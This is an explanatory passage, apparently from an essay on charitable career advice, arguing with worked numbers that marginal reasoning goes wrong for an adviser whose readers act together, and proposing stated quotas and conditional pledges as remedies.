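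Suppose the law in the earlier table has 5,000 supporters, and a careers charity has another 5,000 readers who could either join them or do 20 units of good each in other work. The charity estimates that one more supporter would add 0.0015 units, so it advises every reader to do the other work. Together the readers produce 100,000 units, which is 400,000 fewer than they would have produced in expectation if they had all joined the campaign, even though the advice was correct for each reader individually. Refusals to work at AI companies can raise the same problem.

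The charity shouldn't simply reverse its advice, because the larger figure depends on nearly everyone following it. If only 2,000 readers join, the chance of passing reaches about 0.1 per cent, so they add 1,350 units to the campaign and give up 40,000 elsewhere. The campaign is the better choice only once about 3,500 join.

Marginal reasoning is therefore right for a person whose choice won't affect anyone else's. A reader who knows that the other 4,999 have decided to stay away should stay away too, just as the rescuer with a replacement on the platform should go and save the other ten people. Similarly, a donor who thinks AI safety deserves a larger share of the world's charitable spending should still give her next $1,000 elsewhere if she finds it would do more good there, because she controls only her own spending.

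An adviser with thousands of readers is in a different position, because publishing advice changes what those readers do. The adviser could help by stating quantities, for instance that a field could use another 200 people with a certain skill, and withdrawing the advice when the 200 have arrived. Where the benefit jumps once enough people take part, the adviser can collect conditional pledges, in which each reader promises to join the campaign if at least 4,000 others do the same. If 4,500 sign, they raise the law's chance of passing to about 31 per cent, which is worth 309,000 units against the 90,000 they would have produced elsewhere. If only 2,000 sign, they can all carry on with their other work.
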